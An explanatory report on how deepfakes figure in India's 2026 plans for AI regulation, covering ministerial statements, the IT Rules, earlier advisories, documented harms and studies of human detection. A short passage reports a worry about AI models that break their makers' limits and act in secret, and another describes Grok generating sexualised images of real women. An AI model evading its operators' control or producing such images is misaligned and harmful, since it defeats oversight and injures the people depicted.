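# Deepfakes in India's 2026 plans for AI regulation

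## What did India announce about deepfakes in October 2026?

On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, promised that a consultation paper on regulating artificial intelligence would appear within a month, and named deepfakes as one of its subjects. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person or event falsely. Press reports of Vaishnaw's remarks describe no new duty, penalty or ban. By 6 December the paper had not appeared.

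India already has binding rules on deepfakes, in force since 20 February 2026. They require labels on realistic AI-made media. They also require AI-generated content to be removed within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

### The speech of 8 October

Vaishnaw was speaking at the India launch of the *World Development Report 2026*, a yearly World Bank report that this time deals with AI. He said it was time for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and that the consultation paper would form its basis. He told the audience, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," which suggests that officials had yet to write it and that a month would be a rather tight deadline.

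Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". One of his reasons was that their quality improves every day, according to the news agency PTI's account in Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). The New Indian Express added that people find it increasingly hard to tell them from genuine content. "People believe them, and it sets a totally wrong precedent," Vaishnaw said, adding that people "get lured into doing wrong things and believing wrong things".

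That argument is about deception, so it fits a fake video that sells a fraudulent investment or puts invented words in a politician's mouth. It fits sexual deepfakes less well, because a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video is harmed even if every viewer knows the video is fake. A law based on these remarks alone would concentrate on whether content misleads, and could give too little weight to whether the person shown consented.

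"The industry has to take the primary responsibility," Vaishnaw said, according to The New Indian Express, with deepfakes among his concerns. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* quotes him similarly: "The bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry." It is less clear what he meant by "industry," which Free Press Journal took to mean businesses that develop and deploy AI systems. A deepfake usually involves at least two companies, one whose software generated it and another whose platform spread it. In the quoted remarks, Vaishnaw does not divide the responsibility between them, though that division would determine much of a law's effect.

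Vaishnaw also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", the government's phrase for combining legal duties with technical tools such as labels and detectors.

### The law that already applies

Vaishnaw heads the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes India's rules for online services under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on online content. Once Parliament has passed an Act, a ministry can make detailed rules under it without a new law. MeitY did so in 2021 with the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, known as the IT Rules. The February measures on deepfakes amend those rules, as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

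The intermediaries in the rules' long title are services that store or transmit other people's content, such as social networks, web hosts and messaging apps. They matter here because of a legal protection called safe harbour.

Suppose a swindler uploads a deepfake in which a well-known banker recommends a worthless investment. The swindler is liable for it. Section 79 of the IT Act protects the site from liability for what its users post, provided the site follows the IT Rules and takes content down when a court or an authorised government body orders it to. A site that ignores such an order can lose this protection. A victim or a prosecutor can then pursue the site over the video under whichever other law the video breaks, but must still prove the case. Large platforms carry far more material than they could check in advance, so they value the protection highly, and the threat of losing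 it gives the IT Rules much of their force.

A consultation paper comes at a much earlier stage. It sets out proposals, invites comment and binds nobody. After reading the comments, MeitY could amend the IT Rules again, which it can do on its own authority but only within the limits of the IT Act. Or it could draft a bill, which can create wholly new duties but needs the approval of Parliament. The ministry has little control over the timing of a bill. S Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said in July 2026 that officials could prepare draft legislation but that he could not comment on when it would come out, The Pioneer reported.

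### How central were deepfakes?

Vaishnaw said that safety in the use of AI was "the most important point". He also listed cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders that he associated with AI, teaching new skills, and making sure that no section of society is left behind. PTI's account mentions deepfakes as one example of "AI harms".

The New Indian Express reported that Vaishnaw's speech also described a new way for government departments to buy AI systems, from a list of approved firms and start-ups, and a plan to secure computing capacity for five years. He put demand at 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, with a first tender for 5,000.

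News outlets differed in how prominently they featured deepfakes. The New Indian Express put them in its headline alongside safety. Jagran went further and led with them in its Hindi headline, *'समाज के लिए बड़ा खतरा है डीपफेक'* ("deepfakes are a big danger to society"). The phrase is in quotation marks, though the English-language reports have Vaishnaw using the milder word "nuisance". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) left deepfakes out of the headline but paired them with AI safety in the opening sentence. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) and Business Today's *'Time has come'* (2026) mention them in neither headline nor summary. Both emphasize regulation itself, and Business Today also emphasizes safety and skills. Aashish Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30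 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) also omits deepfakes from its list of the paper's aims, which runs from safety and security through a "human-first approach" and skilling to inclusion and the restriction of harms.

| Report of the speech | Deepfakes in the headline? | Deepfakes in the summary or opening? |
|---|---|---|
| The New Indian Express | Yes, with safety | Yes |
| Jagran | Yes, as the lead | Yes, after AI safety |
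| IANS | No | Yes, with AI safety |
| Rediff (from PTI) | No | Yes, after AI safety |
| Free Press Journal | No | Yes, after AI safety |
| Hindustan Times | No | No |
| Business Today | No | No |
| Aryan | No | No |

Of the eight reports, two mention deepfakes in the headline and five mention them near the top. The New Indian Express wrote that deepfakes would be "a major area of focus", but the phrase is not in quotation marks in the article and may be the reporter's own. The attention Vaishnaw gave the subject supports the description. He appears to have named most of the other harms in passing, but he explained why deepfakes worried him.

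The ranking should not carry too much weight either, because Vaishnaw's categories overlap. "Safety related to AI use" and "user harm" could both easily include protection from deepfakes. The ministry's view of the gaps in existing law is a better guide. In July, Krishnan said existing provisions were so far adequate for the initial concerns about deepfakes and other synthetic content, though he also argued that the time had probably come for separate AI legislation. If his ministry still considered those provisions adequate in October, deepfakes were a leading example of what AI regulation is meant to address, but a weak reason for a new law.

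### The statement of 23 October

Two weeks later, Vaishnaw spoke more plainly about legislation at the NDTV World Summit, a conference hosted by an Indian news broadcaster in New Delhi. He said AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The reports on 8 October had mostly spoken of "regulations" and a "framework", which could mean more amendments to the IT Rules, whereas a law requires a bill in Parliament. He had already called for an AI-specific law in a June interview, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* (2026), but he had now tied it to the promised consultation paper.

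The timetable had become less specific. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw gave no date, only "the coming weeks". That could still meet the original deadline, which was about two weeks away.

He said banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance were adopting AI fast, but he set out no draft obligations for them. He wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses. He also urged the countries with the three or four strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. According to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language report *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* ("A law to control AI?", 2026), he put human safety first and insisted that AI must always stay under human control. The paper would seek the views of citizens, experts and companies.

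Neither EconoTimes nor Andhrajyothy mentions deepfakes. This is thin evidence that Vaishnaw had lost interest in them, since the reporters may have left out a remark about them. It does show how quickly coverage of the same promised paper could move to other risks. Andhrajyothy opened its story with a worldwide worry about AI models that break the limits their makers set and act in secret, and added that the heads of AI companies were asking governments for strict laws. Labels, takedowns and penalties for the uploader are remedies for people who misuse a working tool to forge videos. They have little bearing on a model that escapes its operator's control.

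### The delay

The one-month period ended on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the paper's delay on developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper placed the delay in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. It is unclear when the ministry now expects to publish the paper.

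No text of the paper, including any draft, outline or list of questions, is known to be public. Any account of its contents, including the claim that deepfakes will be a main subject, is based on what Vaishnaw said in October.

The ministry's explanation may mean that officials are widening the paper to cover the most capable models, in which case deepfakes will probably take up a smaller share of it than the October coverage implied. Or the deadline may have been too short from the start, and recent events gave the ministry a respectable reason for missing it. In neither case would deepfakes be the cause of the delay. Both explanations may be true, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

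For someone who finds a deepfake of themselves online, the delay changes little for now. The February rules still apply, and MeitY can tighten them without waiting for the paper. It had already proposed doing so by July, when The Pioneer reported that the government wanted labels on AI-generated video to stay visible throughout the clip.

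## Why did the government move from voluntary guidelines to a promised AI law?

On 19 December 2025, the Indian government told Parliament that the country did not need a general law on AI. Less than six months later, Vaishnaw said that it did. Officials have explained the change only in broad terms, saying that the IT Act is old and that AI has brought new risks. Deepfakes do little to explain the change, because MeitY had already written binding rules for them when it decided that existing law was not enough.

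### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

MeitY first responded to deepfakes with an advisory, a notice setting out how a ministry expects companies to comply with the law. The December 2023 advisory directed social media platforms to apply the existing IT Rules to deepfakes, according to LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*.

On 1 March 2024 MeitY went much further and told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to warn users in a pop-up that the output might be wrong, and to embed metadata in AI-generated content so that its origin could be traced. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, described the order as part of closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies before a national election. The order came after Google's Gemini chatbot had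 answered a journalist's question about the prime minister, and that answer, rather than a deepfake, may have prompted what was the most restrictive measure of the period.

The permission requirement lasted two weeks. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that many start-up founders called it a bad move. Experts feared it would stifle young companies, and MeitY had not given uniform definitions of "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet", according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Every language model makes mistakes, so without clear definitions a company could not tell whether its own model was unreliable enough to need permission.

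On 15 March MeitY issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling of AI-generated content. Its stated reason was that platforms were "often negligent" about their duties under the IT Rules, according to LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models, Calls for Labelling Content* (2024). Udayavani (2024) quoted a clause on services whose software lets people synthetically create or alter text, audio or video.

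It was doubtful whether MeitY's advisory on AI models was binding. According to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a law firm's note, MeitY had not made clear which legal provision it was relying on or what kind of label would be acceptable. Platforms therefore had to guess how to comply, and could argue that they did not have to. The February 2026 amendment gave labelling a firmer legal basis by writing it into the IT Rules.

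### The Guidelines of November 2025

Meanwhile MeitY was working on a policy for AI as a whole. In January 2025 it published a draft that promoted self-regulation and received more than 2,500 comments, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*. In July it appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Madras, to revise the draft.

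The result was MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November 2025. IANS mistakenly placed the release "earlier this year" in its report on Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October 2026. *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau, gives the 2025 date.

The Guidelines begin with seven principles, or "sutras", which the committee adapted from a report for India's central bank:

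- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The principle of "Innovation over restraint" has the clearest consequences for regulation. The committee wanted responsible innovation to take priority over caution, other things being equal. Its recommendations cover infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

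The Guidelines do not bind any company. The committee proposed voluntary standards and commitments, with rewards such as official certification for firms that adopt them. Existing regulators would enforce existing laws in their own sectors. The committee judged that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". Krishnan, who wrote the foreword, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage and would strengthen existing laws instead, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*.

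The committee already had some legislation on its agenda in November 2025. Its action plan lists amendments to existing laws as a medium-term step and new laws, to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities", as a long-term one. The committee also wanted changes to the IT Act itself, which only Parliament can make. An AI law is therefore a smaller change in policy than the headlines of 2026 suggest.

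The proposed changes to the IT Act matter for deepfakes because the IT Rules place their duties on intermediaries. The Act defines intermediaries broadly, to include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, all of which handle material that other people supply. An image generator is harder to classify because the user supplies a sentence and the system makes the picture. Safe harbour covers only services that do not start a transmission, choose who receives it or modify its content, so the committee thought that many AI systems that generate or modify content would not qualify. It asked for an amendment to settle how the law classifies such systems, what their obligations are and who is liable when something goes wrong.

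### Deepfakes in the Guidelines

The committee described harmful deepfakes as "a growing menace to society" that required immediate action, and noted that they harm women most. Yet its first example of an AI risk that existing law could address was also impersonation by deepfake. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes people who cheat by using a computer to impersonate someone. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's 2023 criminal code, has offences of forgery, obscenity and defamation that may also apply.

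Those offences are useful against swindlers the police can find, but much less useful to someone trying to tell whether a video is real. To address this, the committee turned to content authentication, which means establishing whether an AI system made or altered an item. It discussed watermarks and C2PA, an industry standard for provenance metadata, which is data attached to a file that records how and with what tool the file was made. It also warned that malicious users can get around such safeguards and that tracing content can threaten privacy.

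The voluntary guidelines offered slow remedies for a problem that needed immediate action. An expert committee would develop global standards for authentication. A proposed AI Governance Group, drawn from several ministries and regulators, would review India's rules and could recommend "additional legal measures if necessary".

MeitY did not wait for either body and was already consulting the public on a draft amendment to the IT Rules when the Guidelines came out. The draft would make labels compulsory on social media, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025). *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes the amendment, which took effect in February 2026, as India's first binding rules specific to AI. The government was moving towards compulsory rules on deepfakes, while keeping its general AI policy voluntary, before anyone in office called for an AI law.

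### From "not required" to "a requirement"

On 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning one law for all sectors, was not required at this stage. He said the government could rely on the IT Act, the data protection law and the rules of individual sectors, while flexible principles would encourage firms to adopt AI without stifling innovation. He added that the government was funding research into deepfake detection at leading institutions.

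Prasada also told the house that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but acknowledged in the same statement that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Voluntary guidelines seem unable to stop a company from deploying a system that no existing law forbids.

On 9 June 2026, PTI asked Vaishnaw whether India would pass a dedicated AI law or keep amending the rules under the IT Act. He called the topic complex but said, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law," because AI had made the world very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Act (Rediff, *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). He said the government was talking to the industry and still wanted to balance innovation against the safety of citizens.

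Krishnan followed on 3 July, speaking to reporters at a cybersecurity event. He said Indian law had been adequate for the "initial concerns" about AI. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) identified these as deepfakes and labour-related issues, among others. "We addressed these by making new rules under the existing laws," Krishnan said, but he added that India might need a dedicated law as the technology developed and new threats emerged. Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच* (2026) similarly reported that the government had already tightened the rules on deepfakes and labelling and would now turn to the wider use of AI.

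### What changed in those months?

Vaishnaw's reason is true, but it does not explain the timing. The IT Act was already 25 years old in November 2025, when MeitY's committee made the same complaint about its age and concluded that Parliament should amend it. Something else must have persuaded ministers that amendments would not be enough, or at least that a new law would be a better way to make the changes.

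Krishnan's reference to new threats fits the timing better, but he was vague about what they were. In October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" but, as EconoTimes observed, he did not say what had prompted the government to change its position.

Bhutia argues in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that governments around the world are giving up light regulation because powerful new models have raised fears about cybersecurity. Bhutia's examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, and an order by US President Donald Trump on screening models before release. India seems to fit this pattern. Krishnan linked AI with cybersecurity when he raised the idea of a law, and in December MeitY blamed developments in advanced models for the delay to its consultation paper, as Hindustan Times reported.

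This is probably the best explanation available, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. An official at a cybersecurity event will naturally talk about cybersecurity, and no Indian official in these reports says that a particular model or attack changed the government's mind.

Pattanaik wants a law for a different reason. A single ministry makes the existing rules and Parliament never votes on them, so they are easy to issue and just as easy to reverse. He cites the permission requirement of March 2024, which MeitY withdrew after the industry protested. But easy reversal was also an advantage in that case, because the requirement was badly drafted and MeitY could withdraw it in two weeks. Parliament would have needed far longer to repair a badly drafted Act.

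He also wants a law that binds both the state and companies. He describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a government computer system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to review the decision. This is a strong argument for legislation, though it is unrelated to deepfakes. It is a weaker explanation of why the government promised a law, since neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan has complained that his ministry has too much freedom to make rules or that the state needs closer supervision.

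Krishnan's account still sits awkwardly with Vaishnaw's October speech, since it makes deepfakes the AI problem that existing law had handled best.

The two positions can be reconciled. Krishnan said only that the law had been adequate so far, and the February rules had then been in force for less than five months. The reports of his remarks include no figures on how many platforms complied or how many victims got a fake removed. His ministry had also proposed stricter labels by then, so it evidently did not regard the rules as finished. Alternatively, deepfakes may be the easiest AI risk to explain to the public, since far more people have seen a fake video of a celebrity than have heard of an AI model that finds security flaws.

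So far, neither Krishnan nor Vaishnaw has publicly pointed to cases that the February rules failed to deal with. The ministry should be able to do so if Krishnan was too optimistic in July. If he was right, most of a new law should be about something other than deepfakes.

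## How much harm do deepfakes do in India?

Deepfakes have hurt people in India in well-documented cases, but nobody appears to have counted how many people have been harmed. Police forces, a helpline and fact-checkers have each recorded a small part of the problem. The evidence for action in their records is strongest for sexual images, which mostly harm women outside public life, and weaker for elections. AI-made material was rare in the false content of 2024 and more common by 2025, but still a minority.

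### Police figures

Indian police registered 86,420 cybercrime cases in 2023, up from 9,622 in 2014, according to BOOM's *Cybercrime Cases Surge to 86,420 in 2023, Centre Tells Lok Sabha*, which draws on a Home Ministry reply to the lower house of Parliament. The ministry mentioned offences including online fraud, stalking, fake profiles and obscene content, but not deepfakes. The total therefore doesn't separate fraud that used a forged video from fraud that used a forged email.

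Police in Karnataka, the southern state that includes Bengaluru, registered seven cases linked to deepfakes in 2024 and five more by the end of February 2025, according to The Hindu's *Karnataka reports 12 deepfake-related cybercrime cases in two years* (2025). The state recorded 21,889 cybercrimes of all kinds in 2023, more than any other state. The number of deepfake victims is surely far higher than twelve, because a case is counted only if someone recognises the fake and goes to the police, and the officer records that AI was involved. The monthly rate rose about fourfold in early 2025, but with numbers this small, a few extra complaints would be enough to cause that rise.

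In a status report to the Delhi High Court on a group of petitions about deepfakes, MeitY described a rise in AI-driven scams after recent elections and in deepfakes of women during state elections, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise*. Vajiram & Ravi's summary of the report, *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*, adds that the government had asked its cybercrime coordination centre to gather data on deepfake cases from the police, and that the ministry had yet to consult victims. MeitY may well have been right about the trend, but it did not yet have national data to measure it.

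### Investment and impersonation fraud

A parliamentary committee discussed deepfake fraud in an August 2025 report. It cited cases of swindlers tricking people into transferring money after video calls, according to Storyboard18's *Parliament Panel sounds alarm on AI deepfakes, crime-as-a-service*. Criminals can now hire deepfake generators on the dark web, as they already hire phishing kits and money launderers, so swindlers no longer need much technical skill.

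Narayana Murthy, a founder of the IT company Infosys, warned the public in 2023 after fake images and videos of him surfaced, The Hindu reported. The Home Ministry has also issued an advisory on criminals who use deepfake videos and invented identities against the financial system, according to Madhyamam's *Centre warns of rising AI deepfake threat to financial security*.

There seems to be no reliable total for the money lost to deepfakes in India. The best available evidence of scale is from fact-checkers. BOOM's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025) lists fake investment schemes, health scams and claims about the general election as the three main subjects of the AI-made falsehoods it examined in 2024. BOOM's staff can find advertisements that circulate in public but not private video calls, and a victim who loses money through such a call may never learn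 whether the caller's face was synthetic.

### The Rashmika Mandanna video

In November 2023 a video that appeared to show the film star Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media. Someone had put her face on footage of a British woman. "Something like this is honestly, extremely scary," Mandanna said, according to The Quint's *Main Accused in Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Video Case Arrested, Police Says*.

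The Delhi Commission for Women complained to the police, who opened a case on 10 November under existing laws against forgery, forgery intended to harm a reputation, identity theft and violation of privacy. On 20 January 2024 they arrested an engineering graduate in his early twenties from Guntur, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, The Tribune reported. He ran a Mandanna fan page on Instagram, and police said he had made the video to gain followers. ThePrint's *Andhra engineer held for viral Rashmika Mandanna deepfake* gives the same motive.

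Police took ten weeks to arrest the man, and by then he had deleted the posts, renamed the page and wiped files from his devices, which investigators had to recover. Police said he was frightened when the video became national news and he saw film stars condemning it, according to Free Press Journal's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row*. A woman without famous colleagues could not have counted on publicity to get the video off his page.

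The case also led to questions in Parliament. On 6 December 2023, four members of the lower house asked whether the government had received complaints about deepfakes and whether it had made a law against them, according to MeitY's *Complaints of Deepfake Technique* (2023).

### Grok and the ministry's notice to X

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok produced the images, which appeared on X. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of the upper house, complained to the minister, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *'Remove AI-generated explicit content within 72 hours'; Central govt's ultimatum to X* (2026).

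MeitY wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India on 2 January. The letter accused the company of a "failure to observe statutory due diligence obligations" under the IT Act, according to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. These are the duties on which safe harbour depends. MeitY told X that following the IT Act and the IT Rules "is not optional", the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported. It set out several demands:

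- X had to remove the unlawful images and stop users from making more.
- It had to review how Grok handles requests and whether its safeguards block forbidden pictures, a demand that Tech Policy Press describes as a deep audit of the system's technical design.
- It had to suspend, close or otherwise act against accounts that used Grok to make sexually explicit images of women and children, according to Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026).
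- It had to report within 72 hours on what it had done.

X had replied by 8 January, but MeitY was reportedly dissatisfied and asked for more information, according to Mondaq (2026). X took down content and deleted 600 accounts, and government sources said it had "accepted its mistake" and would follow Indian law, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. The number of deleted accounts doesn't show how many women were affected, and neither X nor MeitY appears to have published the number of people in India whose photographs users altered.

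MeitY acted about seven weeks before the February rules took effect. The episode lends some support to Krishnan's view that existing law could cope with deepfakes, since a large foreign company gave in within weeks. But the ministry stepped in only after the images had spread and a member of Parliament had complained, so the law helped deal with the harm but did not prevent it.

Grok made the images and X displayed them, so MeitY could deal with both in one letter and did not have to choose between the maker of a tool and the platform that spreads its output.

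### Sexual images of women who are not famous

Film stars are not typical victims of this abuse. According to NWMI, a network of women in the Indian media, 92% of the women who reported deepfake abuse to the online safety helpline Meri Trustline were not celebrities.

The helpline's records are the best figures available on sexual deepfakes in India, but they cover few cases. The RATI Foundation, a Mumbai charity, has run the helpline since 2022. It has handled more than 482 cases, of which about 10% involved digitally manipulated material, according to Al Jazeera's *‘Looked so real’*. That is roughly 50 cases, so the 92% probably describes a few dozen women. StopVAW's *India* (2025) also gives 10%, but for images manipulated with AI. That is a narrower category than "digitally manipulated", which includes faces pasted onto bodies with ordinary photo software. The count leaves out everyone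 who has never heard of the helpline, is too ashamed to call or does not know that the images exist.

A mechanical engineer used a real woman's likeness to create an online persona called "Babydoll Archi" and sold sexualised images of her to subscribers. Police arrested him in July 2025, five years after he began, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. By then, pornographic websites had indexed the real woman's name, and news outlets had promoted the persona without checking whether it was a real person. The woman withdrew from public life.

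Other women withdraw before they are targeted. StopVAW reports that some avoid cameras, leave social media or replace their profile pictures with drawings. Police and helpline totals won't include this withdrawal, though it may affect far more women than the abuse itself.

The Washington-based Center for the Study of Organized Hate analysed 1,326 AI-made images and videos posted by 297 public accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. Sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most interactions, more than 6.7 million, Al Jazeera reported. This shows strong demand on those accounts, but not how common the images are across Indian social media, and the images don't necessarily depict real women.

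The press reports much larger numbers. Pi-labs, which sells deepfake detection, says that deepfakes targeting women have increased by 900% "in recent years" and that 62% of abuse cases involving women go unreported, according to MediaNews4U's *62% of deepfake abuse cases involving women go unreported due to stigma* (2026). The first figure is impossible to check because "recent years" is too vague, and the second would require a count of cases that nobody reported. Both could be right, but lawmakers should not base a law on them.

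### Politics and elections

Studies of India's general election of April to June 2024 found very few political deepfakes, although the election had been expected to be a major test of them. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, and his colleagues collected WhatsApp messages from about 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Of 1,858 messages that had gone viral, about 1% contained AI-made content, according to Tech Policy Press. Google's Project Shakti, which checked election stories, found AI in 2% of those it reviewed.

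The WhatsApp sample was not representative, as Garimella acknowledges in a summary for Rutgers, and it left out audio, which is easy to fake. But a third source supports the same conclusion. Indian fact-checkers opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024 for audio and video that the public suspected was AI-made, and it received hundreds of files, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). Pamposh Raina, who runs the unit behind the tipline, said that most of what people sent in involved simple editing rather than AI, BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reported. This is telling because people were sending in files they already suspected were AI-made.

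Garimella's summary suggests that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had little need for generative AI because it already had a large network for spreading material on WhatsApp. A party with that reach can mislead many people with an old photograph and a false caption.

Later elections changed this picture, though less than the headlines suggest. Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, counted 219 AI-made items among BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks for 2025, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. The number of AI-made items roughly doubled, from 108, and their share rose faster because BOOM published fewer fact-checks overall. Not all 219 were attempts at political deception. Chowdhury classed 78 as "AI slop", meaning low-quality filler that people post to attract clicks, such as footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival or a 120-foot snake.

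The more serious group was 45 fact-checks of deepfakes aimed at prominent Indians. Many of the deepfakes were made after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. In some, General Anil Chauhan, who heads the armed forces, and the navy chief seemed to make damaging admissions about the conflict. In others, Prime Minister Narendra Modi seemed to have apologised to Pakistan. Even one convincing fake of this kind could do real damage during a war.

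In the Bihar state election of 2025, 9 of BOOM's 77 fact-checks (about 12%) dealt with deepfakes of political leaders. In the Delhi election the same year, much of the false material was real footage that someone had cropped or doctored. Alt News, another fact-checker, examined 39 AI-made images or videos in 2025, 10 of which involved political parties. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that deepfakes were also circulating before the state elections of 2026, but it doesn't show how many.

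The WhatsApp study's figure of 1% AI content in 2024 and BOOM's 20% in 2025 are not directly comparable. The study covered all kinds of viral messages, including true ones, whereas BOOM counts items that its staff chose to debunk. Project Shakti's 2% and BOOM's 12% in Bihar are more comparable, since both describe fact-checked election material, and they suggest a real increase. None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their vote.

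### False endorsements by celebrities

A false endorsement uses a famous person's credibility to promote a product or a political party. During the 2024 election, a video appeared to show the actor Ranveer Singh attacking Modi over unemployment and inflation and urging people to vote for the opposition Congress party. Singh had praised Modi in the original video, but someone replaced his words using a clone of his voice, according to Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India*. In Bihar a year later, an altered video made the actor Manoj Bajpayee appear to endorse a regional party, Chowdhury reports.

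The cricketer Virat Kohli was the most frequent target in BOOM's records for 2024, with six fact-checks of deepfake videos and edited images. BOOM counted the distinct fakes it examined, not how many people saw each one or bought what it advertised. NWMI repeats a figure from McAfee, a security software company, that 90% of Indians have been exposed to fake endorsements. People can be exposed to a fake without being harmed by it, and a survey can count only the fakes that people recognised or think they recognised.

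### Can people tell a deepfake from a real recording?

Vaishnaw argues for regulation partly because deepfakes have become so hard to spot. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of real and fake recordings and asking which are which. If half are fake, people who guess will get about 50% right.

Four studies reached rather different results. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers clips of a person speaking, made with seven recent video generators. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which players judged voices. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) and *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) both used videos.

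| Study | Participants | Task | Correct on fakes | Correct on real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Silent five-second videos | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | Videos | 72% | 79% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | English speech | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice* | 110 | 40 videos with sound | 63.3% for both together | |

Shykula and colleagues' volunteers caught only 25.2% of the fake videos from LTX 2.3, a freely available model that had been given the opening frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the genuine videos fake, so they were about as suspicious of the real videos as of the fakes, which is what one would expect if the fakes contained no visible clue. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of swapped or animated faces. The LTX 2.3 score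 is the most relevant to what people will meet online in 2027, because Shykula and colleagues used the newest tools.

Videos from newer models were not always harder to spot, however. The volunteers caught about three-quarters of the videos from Grok Imagine, released in January 2026, but only a third of those that Wan 2.2, released in July 2025, made from a real opening frame. Starting from a real frame made the fakes harder to spot for two of the three models tested with and without one. This matters because someone who wants to fake a particular person will usually have a picture to start from.

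The test differed from ordinary viewing in ways that could make fakes either harder or easier to spot. The clips were short and silent, so viewers could not notice an odd voice or an opinion the speaker would never hold. But they knew they were looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through a phone. Most were students at technical universities, who may be better at spotting fakes than the public.

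Fake still images are no easier to spot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and finds that untrained people often did little better than chance. A meta-analysis that Müller and Choong cite found an average accuracy of 55.5% across 56 earlier studies of all media, with 86,155 participants.

People also overestimate how well they can spot deepfakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and getting feedback and then watching the same videos again raised their accuracy by less than 5 points. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were wrong more often about deepfakes than about real videos but were just as confident.

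Müller and Choong found that players of a game about spotting fake voices recognised real speech less often in 2026 than in 2021, with accuracy down from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players caught fakes almost as often as before, at 71.2% against 72.9%, even though the technology had improved. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of everything. This is plausible, but the later game took part of its real speech from a collection published in 2022, and some of the drop may have come from those recordings being harder to judge. Players in 2026 also caught only 61.3% of the fake voices from commercial services, which are the easiest for a swindler to obtain.

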